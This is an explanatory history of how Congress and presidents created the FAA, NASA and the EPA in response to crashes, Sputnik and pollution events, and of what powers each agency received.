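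Congress did not create an agency to do this work, so Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, set up an Aeronautics Branch in his department and gave much of the work to existing bureaus. The Bureau of Lighthouses, for example, took charge of the airways, whose beacons guided pilots at night. The branch's first head, William MacCracken, had helped to draft the act and had been general counsel of a company that carried airmail.

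The department was often short of money. By late 1935 traffic had grown so much that everyone agreed that a uniform system of air traffic control was needed, but the department could not pay for one. A group of airlines opened the first control center at Newark that December and two more, in Chicago and Cleveland, within months. The department took over all three in July 1936.

### The crash that killed a senator

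On May 6, 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, the new name of the Aeronautics Branch, investigated and blamed the Weather Bureau, the pilot and the airline's ground staff. But the Bureau of Air Commerce was itself responsible for the navigation aids that airline pilots used. In June 1936 a Senate committee under Royal Copeland of New York reported that malfunctioning navigation aids had caused the crash. Time described five days of "virtually unanimous condemnation" of the bureau at the committee's hearings, where one of the bureau's own investigators testified that it had economized "to a hazardous extent."

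Cutting's death helped a campaign for a new agency that was already under way. In March 1934, Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada had introduced his first bill to move the regulation of aviation, and a federal commission had recommended an independent agency in January 1935. More than 30 bills on the subject preceded the one that passed, according to the FAA's chronology. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to give the job to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, and did not change his mind until early 1938. The Post Office and the Commerce Department both stood to lose influence, as Time's *Transport* pointed out. The airlines had formed a trade association in 1936, and its president, Edgar Gorrell, lobbied effectively for a bill. The airlines had a commercial reason to want one, since a regulator that controlled fares and routes would protect them from competition.

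Roosevelt signed the Civil Aeronautics Act in June 1938, more than three years after the crash. It created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, in which five members wrote the safety rules and regulated fares and routes while a separate administrator ran the airways. A three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents, so the officials who maintained the beacons no longer judged whether a faulty beacon had caused a crash.

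The arrangement lasted two years, until Roosevelt used reorganization plans in 1940 to split the authority. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) went back to the Commerce Department, where it controlled air traffic, certified aircraft and enforced the rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote the safety rules, regulated the airlines' business and took over accident investigation. Investigators therefore again belonged to a body whose own rules might have contributed to a crash.

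### The Grand Canyon collision

By the mid-1950s no single agency controlled all U.S. airspace. The CAB wrote the rules for civil flying and the CAA enforced them, but the Air Force, Army and Navy each ran large aviation systems of their own. The retired general Elwood "Pete" Quesada called the committee that was supposed to coordinate them a "conglomerate of conflicting interest." The civil and military authorities had developed separate radio navigation systems and did not agree to combine them until August 1956.

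The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* traces the reform to a January 1955 letter from Nelson Rockefeller, who advised the president on government organization. Rockefeller complained that nobody had taken a good look at the future problems of air transport. A preliminary study followed, and in February 1956 Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan the system the country would need for jet airliners. That spring a Senate subcommittee under Mike Monroney of Oklahoma heard allegations that the Commerce Department was neglecting the CAA, and on June 25 a House subcommittee opened its own hearings on the federal role in aviation.

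On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. It was the country's worst civil aviation disaster up to then. Both planes were flying under visual flight rules, which made the pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The collision was frightening partly because it happened in uncrowded airspace. Air traffic had more than doubled since the end of World War II, and the FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Controllers could keep planes on instrument flight plans apart from each other, but could not separate them from planes whose pilots were flying by sight.

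Congress responded by holding hearings and giving the CAA more money. The agency's funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957, though some of this increase was probably already planned, since fiscal 1957 began the day after the collision. In November the CAA ordered 23 long-range radars for $9 million, its largest purchase of electronic equipment until then. Its total budget reached $565 million in fiscal 1959.

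Curtis also sped up his work, and in April 1957 he sent Eisenhower an interim report proposing a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop a traffic control system for both civil and military aircraft. The Cabinet approved the idea within two days, and that August Eisenhower signed an act that kept Curtis's draft almost word for word. Quesada chaired the board, and its other two members were the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce.

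Curtis warned of "a crisis in the making" in his final report in May 1957. He expected takeoffs and landings to rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975, with much faster planes. The traffic control system was still largely the one engineers had devised two decades earlier for the DC-3, which cruised at about 160 miles per hour. He recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency to manage the airspace for both civil and military users. Congress did not create the agency yet, but in the act that set up the modernization board, it set the board to expire on June 30, 1960, and asked for a plan for an independent aviation authority by January 15, 1959.

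### Two smaller collisions, one new agency

On April 21, 1958, an Air Force fighter hit a United DC-7 near Las Vegas and killed 49 people. On May 20 a military training jet hit a Capital Airlines Viscount over Brunswick, Maryland, and killed 12. Monroney introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency the next day, and Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas introduced the same bill in the House. By May 22 Monroney had 33 cosponsors.

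The White House had planned to send Congress its own bill in January 1959. It now asked the Senate to delay testimony from administration witnesses by two weeks while the Cabinet agreed on a position. On June 6, Quesada told the Cabinet that Monroney's bill would be acceptable if Congress amended it, mainly to make the agency answer to the president and give the military a role. Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress* (1958), sent on June 13, opened with the recent collisions and asked for one organization to manage the airspace. The Senate committee accepted most of Quesada's changes. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, 94 days after Monroney introduced it and less than a month after signing the act that created NASA.

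The 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon was between two airliners, and the CAA already had authority over airliners. It lacked radar, controllers and money, which Congress could supply without creating a new agency. The two collisions of 1958 killed 61 people, fewer than half as many as the Grand Canyon collision, but they were between civil and military aircraft, and a larger CAA budget would not have settled who controlled the airspace they shared. Under the rules of the time, an airliner on an instrument flight plan had no protection from a military pilot flying by sight in the same airspace.

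The other difference is that by 1958 Congress had a plan it could pass. In June 1956 Curtis had been at work for only four months, and no such plan existed. Two years later his report was a year old, Congress had set a deadline for acting on it, and the airlines' trade association had endorsed an independent agency. The Defense and Commerce Departments, which would have to give up authority, had already shared the work of the modernization board for months. When Quesada presented the bill to the Cabinet, senior officials from both departments supported it.

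*Air Law*, a comment on the act in the Michigan Law Review, concluded that it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress to the need for immediate action. That is a fair explanation of the act's timing, but the White House was going to propose an agency within eight months anyway, and the modernization board would have expired in 1960. The collisions therefore probably hastened the agency's creation more than they caused it. Without them, the armed forces might have bargained for better terms, though there is no way to know.

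Existing agencies could make flying safer without waiting for the new one. Eight days after the Maryland collision, the CAB allowed the CAA to ban visual flying in all weather on chosen routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet. Every plane on such a route needed a controller's approval, an arrangement known as positive control. The CAA designated the first five routes in June 1958. The measure was a stopgap, but it shows that part of the danger came from rules the CAB could have changed earlier.

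### The new agency's powers

The Federal Aviation Agency opened on December 31, 1958, with the CAA's staff and offices, the modernization board's research center and the CAB's safety rulemakers. Quesada was its first administrator. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency had a single head, whom the president could dismiss at will. The law required the administrator to be a civilian, so Quesada had to resign his commission as a retired officer. Congress later restored it.

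The 1958 act gave the agency control of the navigable airspace and power over civil and military flights within it, the main thing its predecessors had lacked. The agency could also write safety rules, license pilots, certify new aircraft designs, and issue emergency orders. An airline or pilot who lost a certificate could appeal to the CAB, which could overturn the decision. The agency used its control of the airspace gradually, making the first positive control routes permanent in September 1959 and extending positive control to wider areas from late 1960.

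The agency faced little competition from local governments in regulating flights. In 1956 a federal appeals court had struck down a ban on flights below 1,000 feet imposed by Cedarhurst, a village near what is now Kennedy Airport, because Congress had preempted the regulation of air traffic. In 1968 the same court struck down a noise ordinance in nearby Hempstead on similar grounds.

The 1958 act kept the dual mandate, listing the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" alongside safety among the administrator's duties. Congress did not revise that wording until 1996, after a ValuJet crash in the Florida Everglades killed 110 people. It made safety the highest priority and dropped the word "promotion," but still told the FAA to encourage and develop civil aviation.

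In December 1960 a United DC-8 flew past the point to which controllers had cleared it and hit a TWA Super Constellation over New York City. All 128 people on the two planes died, the same number as at the Grand Canyon, and the wreckage killed others on the ground in Brooklyn. This time the Federal Aviation Agency already had the power to respond, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Three Mile Island. It required pilots on instrument flight plans to report failures of their navigation or radio equipment, and it limited planes to 250 knots below 10,000 feet near their destination airports.

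### Separating the investigator

Curtis had wanted the new agency to investigate accidents too. Congress instead left that job with the CAB, which had just lost most of its authority over safety rules. The new agency could take part in an investigation, but only the CAB could determine the probable cause. Congress had in effect restored the 1938 separation between regulating safety and investigating accidents.

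The next change came about because President Lyndon Johnson wanted one department to coordinate transportation policy, not because of a crash. Congress created the Department of Transportation in 1966. It opened on April 1, 1967, and absorbed the Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration. Accident investigation moved from the CAB to a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board was at first attached to the department, but Congress made it fully independent through a 1974 act.

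The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. Because it has no rules of its own to defend, it can criticize the FAA more freely than the Bureau of Air Commerce could criticize itself in 1935. However, the FAA may reject its recommendations or take years to adopt them.

### The 737 MAX

The 1958 act also allowed the agency to delegate aircraft inspection and testing to qualified private persons. The FAA came to rely on manufacturers' employees for much of its certification work, so it did not have to match the industry's engineering staff. In October 2018 Congress directed the FAA by law to make full use of such delegation.

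Later that month, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know. After the first crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them on March 13, after most other countries had done so.

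Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. Manufacturers' employees can still certify work on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve each of them individually, and their employers face penalties for interfering with their work. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical systems for large airliners until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

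In 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of this work had made retaliation against its certification staff harder but still possible. The FAA already had broad legal powers in 2018, and Congress mainly changed how far the agency could delegate them to the companies it regulates.

### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the same kind of accident as the two in 1958, and it happened in airspace that the FAA had controlled for more than 66 years. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a system that most aircraft near busy airports must use. The rules did not require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy,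 said that ADS-B In would have prevented the collision if both aircraft had carried it. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), the board also found that the FAA had missed years of warning signs.

In July 2025 Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion to modernize air traffic control, but it took much longer to agree on safety rules. The Senate and the House passed competing bills, and the House version tried to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the board was still pressing Congress to reconcile the two bills in July 2026. Negotiators settled the civilian provisions in November, but the military ones held up the final text until December 7.

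The agreed bill, the ROTOR Act, needed the consent of four committees, two of them responsible for the armed services. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine military flights would no longer be exempt from broadcasting their position, and the FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country. The deadline for installing ADS-B In is 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The bill would also set up an office to coordinate the FAA and the Defense Department. Congress had tried to solve that coordination problem in 1958 by giving one agency authority over both civil and military flights. When the deal was announced, the bill's sponsors expected to attach it to a year-end package that Congress would vote on within days.

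## NASA and the shock of Sputnik, 1957 to 1958

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) runs the civilian space program of the United States. Congress created it in July 1958, less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik did no physical harm, but it alarmed Congress because it showed that the Soviet Union had got ahead. Congress gave NASA the job of building and flying spacecraft, but no power to license or restrict other people's spacecraft.

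### The satellite

The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, an earth science program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Most Americans assumed theirs would go up first. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound sphere, into orbit. It was almost nine times as heavy as the satellite the United States was planning. The rocket worried people more than the satellite did, because a rocket that powerful might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

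The United States was behind partly because the Eisenhower administration had assigned its satellite to Vanguard, a new Navy rocket, so that the project would not interfere with the Army's and Air Force's missiles. In September 1956 an Army missile had flown high enough to launch a satellite. After Sputnik, the deputy secretary of defense told Eisenhower that the Army could have put one into orbit a year or more earlier.

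Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota." One of his reasons, which he could not tell them, was that photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign that the Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles. He remarked privately that the Russians had done the United States a good turn. No country had protested when Sputnik passed overhead, which set a useful precedent for the spy satellites the Air Force was developing.

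Historians disagree about how frightened the public was. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 book on Eisenhower, cites Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists created the sense of crisis. Claude Robinson began a survey within days of the launch and found that 95 percent of Americans knew about Sputnik, but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. He added more data after the first American satellite reached orbit, so his figures may make the public look calmer than it was in October. Even so, they suggest that a focusing event can prompt Congress to act without terrifying most voters.

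### Johnson's hearings

Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, blamed Eisenhower's budgets and demanded an investigation by the full Armed Services Committee. Lyndon Johnson of Texas, the Senate majority leader, had already telephoned the committee's chairman, Richard Russell. They agreed that a subcommittee chaired by Johnson would investigate instead, because they thought Symington would be too partisan. Johnson and Symington were also likely rivals for the 1960 presidential nomination.

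George Reedy, one of Johnson's aides, recalls in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) that a former Senate aide, Charles Brewton, urged him to take up the issue, saying it could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy was persuaded, but he advised Johnson to present the facts without partisanship, and Johnson did so.

On November 3 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. Johnson opened his hearings on November 25. On December 6, during the hearings, the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite ended in an explosion on the launchpad in front of the press. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik."

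The subcommittee heard 73 witnesses and agreed unanimously on its recommendations in January. Glen Wilson, a member of its staff, counted 17 recommendations, only three of them about space. One called for better control of research, either within the Defense Department or through an independent agency. The hearings made space an urgent subject but did not settle who should run it. When the senators asked Eisenhower's adviser Nelson Rockefeller whether civilians or the military should be in charge, he declined to answer.

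### The space committees

When Congress returned in January 1958, several senators introduced bills that would have given responsibility for space to committees they sat on or agencies they favored. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Albert Gore of Tennessee, who served on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wanted to assign it to the Atomic Energy Commission. Hubert Humphrey and Estes Kefauver proposed a Department of Science and Technology.

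On February 5 Johnson introduced a resolution to create a Special Committee on Space and Astronautics and to send it every bill on space. The Senate passed the resolution the next day without dissent. Johnson became chairman, and the other members were leaders of committees with some claim to space, including Appropriations, Armed Services, Commerce and Foreign Relations, so senators who could have held up a bill elsewhere would now help write it. Unlike the select committee on AI that Senator Hickenlooper proposed in 2026, Johnson's committee took jurisdiction over its subject from the existing committees.

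The House created its own select committee on March 5. House members wanted a chairman of Johnson's rank, so they pressed the majority leader, John McCormack of Massachusetts, to take the job, and he reluctantly agreed. Each chamber thus had a committee devoted solely to space, with a powerful chairman, before the White House finished its bill.

### Civilian or military control

The Defense Department had a strong claim to the space program because it had the rockets and the test sites. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Eisenhower had made his science adviser after Sputnik, set out the arguments in *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* (1957). He thought it unwise for a new agency to duplicate the department's test facilities, and he considered it feasible for the department to sponsor all space research.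 But many scientists objected that the military would limit research to its own needs, and they feared that the rest of the world would see American space science as a weapons program.

Killian also considered expanding the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had studied flight since 1915. He worried that a large space program might spoil an organization that worked well at its current size.

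Eisenhower at first preferred to put the space program in the Defense Department. At a meeting with Republican leaders of Congress on February 4, he said he wanted to avoid duplication and that the military uses of space came first. He said he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the moon, because the country had no enemies on the moon. Killian and Vice President Nixon leaned toward a separate civilian agency, and Eisenhower asked his science advisers for a recommendation.

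Notes of this meeting contradict a later account by Willis Shapley, who worked on the military budget at the Bureau of the Budget. In 1992 he recalled that nobody in control had doubted since about November 1957 that the agency would be civilian, but the president was still undecided three months after that November.

In the meantime, Secretary Neil McElroy established the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on February 7 to manage the Defense Department's competing projects, and gave it temporary charge of the space program. Congress authorized the department to run space projects chosen by the president, but only for one year, which left time to design a permanent arrangement.

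By then, Killian's advisers had settled on NACA. They had rejected the AEC because its main work was too far removed from space, and they doubted that Eisenhower would support a new department. Eisenhower approved their plan on March 5. *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency* (Goodpaster, 1958) records his view that scientific research in space should be mainly civilian, even if the military later used the results. ARPA would keep the military projects, and the new agency would report directly to the president.

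### Turning NACA into NASA

NACA had laboratories in Virginia, California and Ohio, and had long worked with the armed forces. Paul Dembling, its general counsel, recalled that NACA was spending about a quarter of its budget on space research when Sputnik went up, but would not say so publicly for fear of criticism from Congress.

According to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, a chapter in a history of the first American crewed spaceflights, NACA headquarters argued in early 1958 that NACA should keep solving problems for other agencies and not run programs itself. Many researchers at its Ames laboratory in California disliked the prospect of fighting for money and managing contractors. But a group at its Langley laboratory in Virginia had been designing, largely in their own time, a capsule to carry a person into orbit. Their work led to Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space.

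Eisenhower sent his proposal to Congress on April 2, and the bill followed on April 14. The Bureau of the Budget, which wrote most of it, wanted a single director in charge, with an advisory board. It thought that bodies like the committee that ran NACA and the five-member commission that ran the AEC spread authority too thinly. Members of the House committee considered a commission like the AEC before accepting a single head.

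Johnson disliked how quickly the bill had been drafted. Gerald Siegel, who in effect ran the staff of Johnson's committee, remembered him calling it "formulated on a motorcycle going through the Pentagon." The House committee heard 48 witnesses over 17 days. Johnson's committee needed only six witnesses because it could rely on the winter hearings. The House passed its version on June 2 and the Senate on June 16.

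The two versions differed mainly over a policy board. Johnson wanted one with its own staff to coordinate civilian and military space work, but Eisenhower thought it would usurp his authority. When the two men met at the White House on July 7, Johnson suggested that the president chair the board himself. Eisenhower agreed, and later told Killian that he had given way to speed up the bill.

Johnson also did not want a joint committee of both houses, but he had left one in the Senate bill as something to trade. The negotiators dropped it, and each chamber created its own permanent space committee. Both houses passed the final text on July 16, and Eisenhower signed it on July 29.

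### What NASA could do

The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (NASA, 1958) made civilian control the general rule, but the Defense Department kept everything "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defense, including the research they required. The president decided which side a disputed project belonged to. This was a practical compromise, since the same rocket could launch a scientific instrument or a spy satellite. Eisenhower later asked Congress to have the president assign each new launch vehicle to either NASA or the Defense Department, whatever its intended use.

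The act abolished NACA and transferred its staff, property, money and records to NASA. It also gave the president four years to move related work from other agencies to NASA. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Aeronautics and Space Act* (1958), Eisenhower called combining space exploration with NACA's older work "a natural evolution."

The transfer let NASA open on October 1, two months after the signing, with nearly 8,000 employees. Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration* describes how the agency then absorbed the Navy's Vanguard team and, in 1960, more than 5,000 people from the Army's missile agency, including the German engineers who had built rockets with Wernher von Braun. NASA's annual budget grew from about $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, after President Kennedy committed the agency to landing a man on the moon.

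NASA's central duty was to "plan, direct, and conduct aeronautical and space activities." It could make rules only about its own operations and the use of its own powers. It could not license a private rocket or fine a company for an unsafe launch, and in 1958 it had no need to, because the government was the only American customer for space launches. NASA therefore did not have a dual mandate like the AEC's.

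### Fear of a rival and fear of harm

In July 1958, Congress created NASA in response to Sputnik, and in August it created the Federal Aviation Agency in response to that year's midair collisions. The collisions had made people want limits on where pilots could fly, so the aviation agency got power over civil and military flights. NASA got laboratories, engineers and contracts because people wanted more rockets, sooner.

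The government's other responses to Sputnik also increased spending without restricting what anyone could do with a rocket. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958, paid for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Defense spending rose by about $2 billion, partly because of Sputnik.

Agencies created out of fear of falling behind a rival therefore tend to speed a technology up, while those created out of fear of harm tend to restrain it. The atomic energy acts of 1946 and 1954 are exceptions. Both owed much to fear of the Soviet Union, but the first imposed a government monopoly and the second required licenses for private reactors.

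Congress can also create an agency that builds things more easily than one that regulates, because regulation imposes costs on companies and so gives them a reason to oppose it. NASA has spent 80 to 90 percent of its budget on outside contractors, and Kraemer notes that spreading the money around the country gave members of Congress a stake in the program. The ten months between Sputnik and the Space Act are therefore a poor guide to how quickly Congress could create a regulator.

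It is unclear how much of that speed was due to Sputnik. Siegel believed that without Johnson the act would not have passed in 1958, though perhaps in 1959 or 1960, and Reedy thought that Sputnik might have led only to a larger missile program. Both had worked for Johnson, and his presidential library helped organize the workshop at which they spoke, so their praise should be discounted somewhat. But Guyford Stever, a scientist who had advised the Air Force and NACA, agreed that Johnson had made the act come sooner, even though he thought satellites were inevitable once there were ballistic missiles. Congress could also build on NACA instead of staffing a new agency from scratch.

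### Who regulates launches

Private companies began trying to launch their own rockets in the early 1980s. One of them, Space Services of Houston, had to seek approval from several federal agencies before a test flight in 1982, because no single agency was in charge. President Reagan made the Department of Transportation the lead agency by executive order in February 1984. That October, the Commercial Space Launch Act gave the Secretary of Transportation power to license private launches and to suspend or revoke licenses. The department moved this work to the FAA in 1995.

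The 1984 act also required the department to encourage the launch industry, so launch regulation began with a dual mandate of its own. That year Congress directed NASA to encourage the commercial use of space but did not make NASA the regulator.

The licensing law does not cover launches the government carries out for itself, so NASA remained responsible for the safety of its own flights. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission blamed a faulty seal in a booster rocket, but also criticized the decision to launch in cold weather and a safety program it called "silent." NASA redesigned the booster and gave its safety office a higher rank, and Congress did not put the shuttle under an outside regulator.

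For private spaceflights, the FAA's main concern is the safety of people on the ground and of other aircraft. In 2004, as companies prepared to sell trips to space, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from writing most rules to protect the people on board, unless a design or practice had already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Congress has since extended the ban several times.

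## The Environmental Protection Agency, 1970

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets and enforces federal limits on pollution of the air, water and land. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the Federal Aviation Agency and NASA, it has no enabling statute. President Nixon formed it from parts of existing agencies through a reorganization plan, a method presidents can no longer use to create an agency. The EPA opened on December 2, 1970, less than five months after he sent the plan to Congress. It started with only the powers of its predecessors, but Congress began adding to them within a month.

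### The spill, the river and Earth Day

Congress passed its first law on water pollution in 1948 and its first on air pollution in 1955, but both left most of the work to the states. Public concern grew during the 1960s. Jack Lewis's *The Birth of EPA* (1985) traces many of the environmental movement's ideas to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 bestseller about the damage done by pesticides.

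On January 28, 1969, a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California. About three million gallons of crude oil escaped, and television viewers saw volunteers trying to clean dying seabirds. The federal government was partly to blame, because the Interior Department had earned money by leasing the seabed to oil companies and had let Union Oil protect the well with less steel casing than federal rules normally required.

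On June 22, 1969, an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. Firefighters put it out in about half an hour. Nobody died, and the fire did roughly $50,000 in damage, mostly to two railroad bridges. The river had burned about a dozen times since 1868. A fire in 1912 had killed five people and one in 1952 had done more than $1.3 million in damage, but neither led to a federal agency. Even Cleveland's newspapers gave the 1969 fire little space. It became famous after Time magazine ran an article about the river that August with a photograph of the 1952 fire.

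The amount of harm therefore does not explain why this fire became a focusing event when worse ones had not. By 1969 many more Americans saw a burning river as a scandal rather than a normal result of industry. Seven months before the fire, Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million in bonds to clean up their water. Llewellyn and Reiser (1973), who studied the environmental movement for the government, began their chronology of the federal response in the fall of 1968, before the spill and the fire.

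Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, got the idea for Earth Day in 1969 from the campus "teach-ins" against the Vietnam War, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970.

### Nixon's rival

Nixon had shown little interest in pollution before he became president, but he did not want to leave the issue to the Democrats. On January 1, 1970, he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which created a small Council on Environmental Quality to advise him. In February he sent Congress a long list of proposals on pollution.

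Nixon's main rival on the issue was Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution. Muskie had run for vice president in 1968 and was a likely opponent for Nixon in 1972. He was already calling for an independent pollution agency, and Nixon's officials took this into account. A 1970 memo from the Department of Health, Education and Welfare warned that Nixon would "look bad to the public" beside Muskie if he put pollution control in a large department, where it would have to compete with powerful interests.

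### The Ash Council's advice

In April 1969 Nixon had asked a group of mostly business executives to study the organization of the executive branch. The group became known as the Ash Council after its leader, Roy Ash, the president of the conglomerate Litton Industries. It sent Nixon its advice on pollution on April 29, 1970, a week after Earth Day (Ash Council, 1970).

The council complained mainly that the government dealt with air, water and land separately, although pollution moves between them. A factory that filters its smoke, for example, may produce solid waste that contaminates the land. The council's memo relied on forecasts, including one of a sevenfold increase in waste from the industries that used the most water, and did not mention the Santa Barbara oil spill or the Cuyahoga River fire.

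The council considered a Department of Natural Resources and Environment, which would have combined pollution control with energy development, parks and the management of public land. It also considered a new bureau within HEW. It rejected both because pollution standards would bind other departments, and a department with its own mission could not judge the others impartially. Interior might favor the development of natural resources, and HEW might put health ahead of everything else. The council also considered a small office that would only set standards, but thought it would lack the staff and money to make them effective. It recommended an independent agency that would set standards, do research, monitor pollution and take action against violators.

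Creating an agency also had a legal advantage. Since 1964, the law had barred presidents from using reorganization plans to create new departments, so the larger department would probably have needed a statute. Nixon asked Congress for a Department of Natural Resources in 1971, but Congress never created it.

The Ash Council wanted the new agency to absorb the Council on Environmental Quality, but Nixon kept that body as a separate group of advisers. The Ash Council could not agree whether to include the Environmental Science Services Administration, which ran the Weather Bureau, and called the choice "political rather than substantive." Including most of it would have more than doubled the agency's staff, to about 13,000. Nixon instead made it the core of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which he created in the Commerce Department through another plan the same day.

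### Reorganization Plan No. 3

Congress had first let a president reorganize agencies in this way in 1932, at Herbert Hoover's request, and periodically renewed the power. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most took effect. Many made minor changes, but Dwight Eisenhower had used one to form HEW in 1953.

Nixon sent Congress Reorganization Plan No. 3 on July 9, 1970. Under the law at the time, a plan took effect unless either house vetoed it by a simple majority within 60 days, not counting long recesses. Neither house could amend it. Opponents therefore needed a majority in at least one house, whereas a minority can often stop an ordinary bill.

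Democrats controlled both houses, but many of them wanted an agency like this, and Muskie had proposed one. Neither house vetoed the plan. It included a further 60-day delay, so the EPA opened on December 2.

The table shows the main programs it took over, with the Ash Council's figures for fiscal 1970.

| Program | Previous home | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Water Quality Administration | Interior | 2,290 | $258.0 million |
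| National Air Pollution Control Administration | HEW | 1,020 | $81.4 million |
| Environmental Control Administration (part) | HEW | 1,865 | $51.4 million |
| Pesticide research and limits on residues in food | Food and Drug Administration, in HEW | 82 | $3.5 million |
| Pesticide registration | Agriculture | 286 | $4.3 million |
| Environmental radiation standards | Atomic Energy Commission | 20 | $0.5 million |

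The figures for the Environmental Control Administration cover the whole agency, but its bureaus for workplace safety and community conditions stayed at HEW, as did some of its radiation work. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970) also transferred some smaller functions to the EPA, such as Interior's studies of how pesticides affect fish and wildlife. It abolished the Federal Radiation Council and gave its work to the EPA. The Atomic Energy Commission lost the power to set radiation limits for the general environment, but it still licensed reactors and enforced the limits on them.

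The Ash Council expected the agency to have about 6,000 employees and spend $821 million in fiscal 1971, mainly because Nixon had proposed a large program of grants for sewage treatment. The EPA later put its opening staff at 5,800 and its budget at $1.4 billion. The higher figure probably includes grants that cities would spend over several years.

The president could not have used an executive order to move work that statutes had assigned to particular departments, though some of the agency's own histories call the plan an executive order.

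The Senate unanimously confirmed William Ruckelshaus, a 38-year-old assistant attorney general, as the first administrator. At his hearing, the chairman of the Senate Committee on Public Works said he hoped the new agency would be "very active." The Washington Post and the New York Times ran only brief articles about its opening, on inside pages. In *Environmental Regulation* (1988), Ruckelshaus recalled that the hardest part at first was combining 15 agencies and parts of agencies into one organization.

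### Old powers and new ones

Like an executive order, a reorganization plan could not give an agency new powers. Nixon told Congress that the EPA might need further legislation, and that proceeding one step at a time was better than risking "organizational indigestion."

Moving a power to a new agency could still change how officials used it. In its first weeks, the EPA asked the Justice Department to sue a steel company for discharging cyanide into the Cuyahoga. In June 1972, Ruckelshaus banned most uses of the pesticide DDT under a law that the Agriculture Department had administered until the EPA opened. The ban also resulted from a lawsuit by environmental groups, who won a court order in 1971 that forced the EPA to begin the process.

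The EPA's most important new powers came from the Clean Air Act amendments, which Nixon signed on December 31, 1970. Muskie had led the work on them in the Senate. Under the previous law, states had set their own air quality standards with federal approval. The amendments required the EPA to set national standards within months, and each state had to submit a plan for meeting them. If a state's plan was inadequate, the EPA had to write one itself. Carmakers had to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. The EPA could take violators to court, where they faced fines of up to $25,000 a day, and private citizens could sue too.

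In 1972 Congress overrode Nixon's veto to pass the Clean Water Act, which made it illegal to discharge pollutants from a pipe into most waters without a permit. Later laws gave the EPA authority over drinking water in 1974 and over toxic chemicals and hazardous waste in 1976. In 1980 Congress created the Superfund program to clean up abandoned waste sites. The plan that created the EPA took less than five months, but the agency acquired most of its main powers over the following decade.

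### An agency without a founding law

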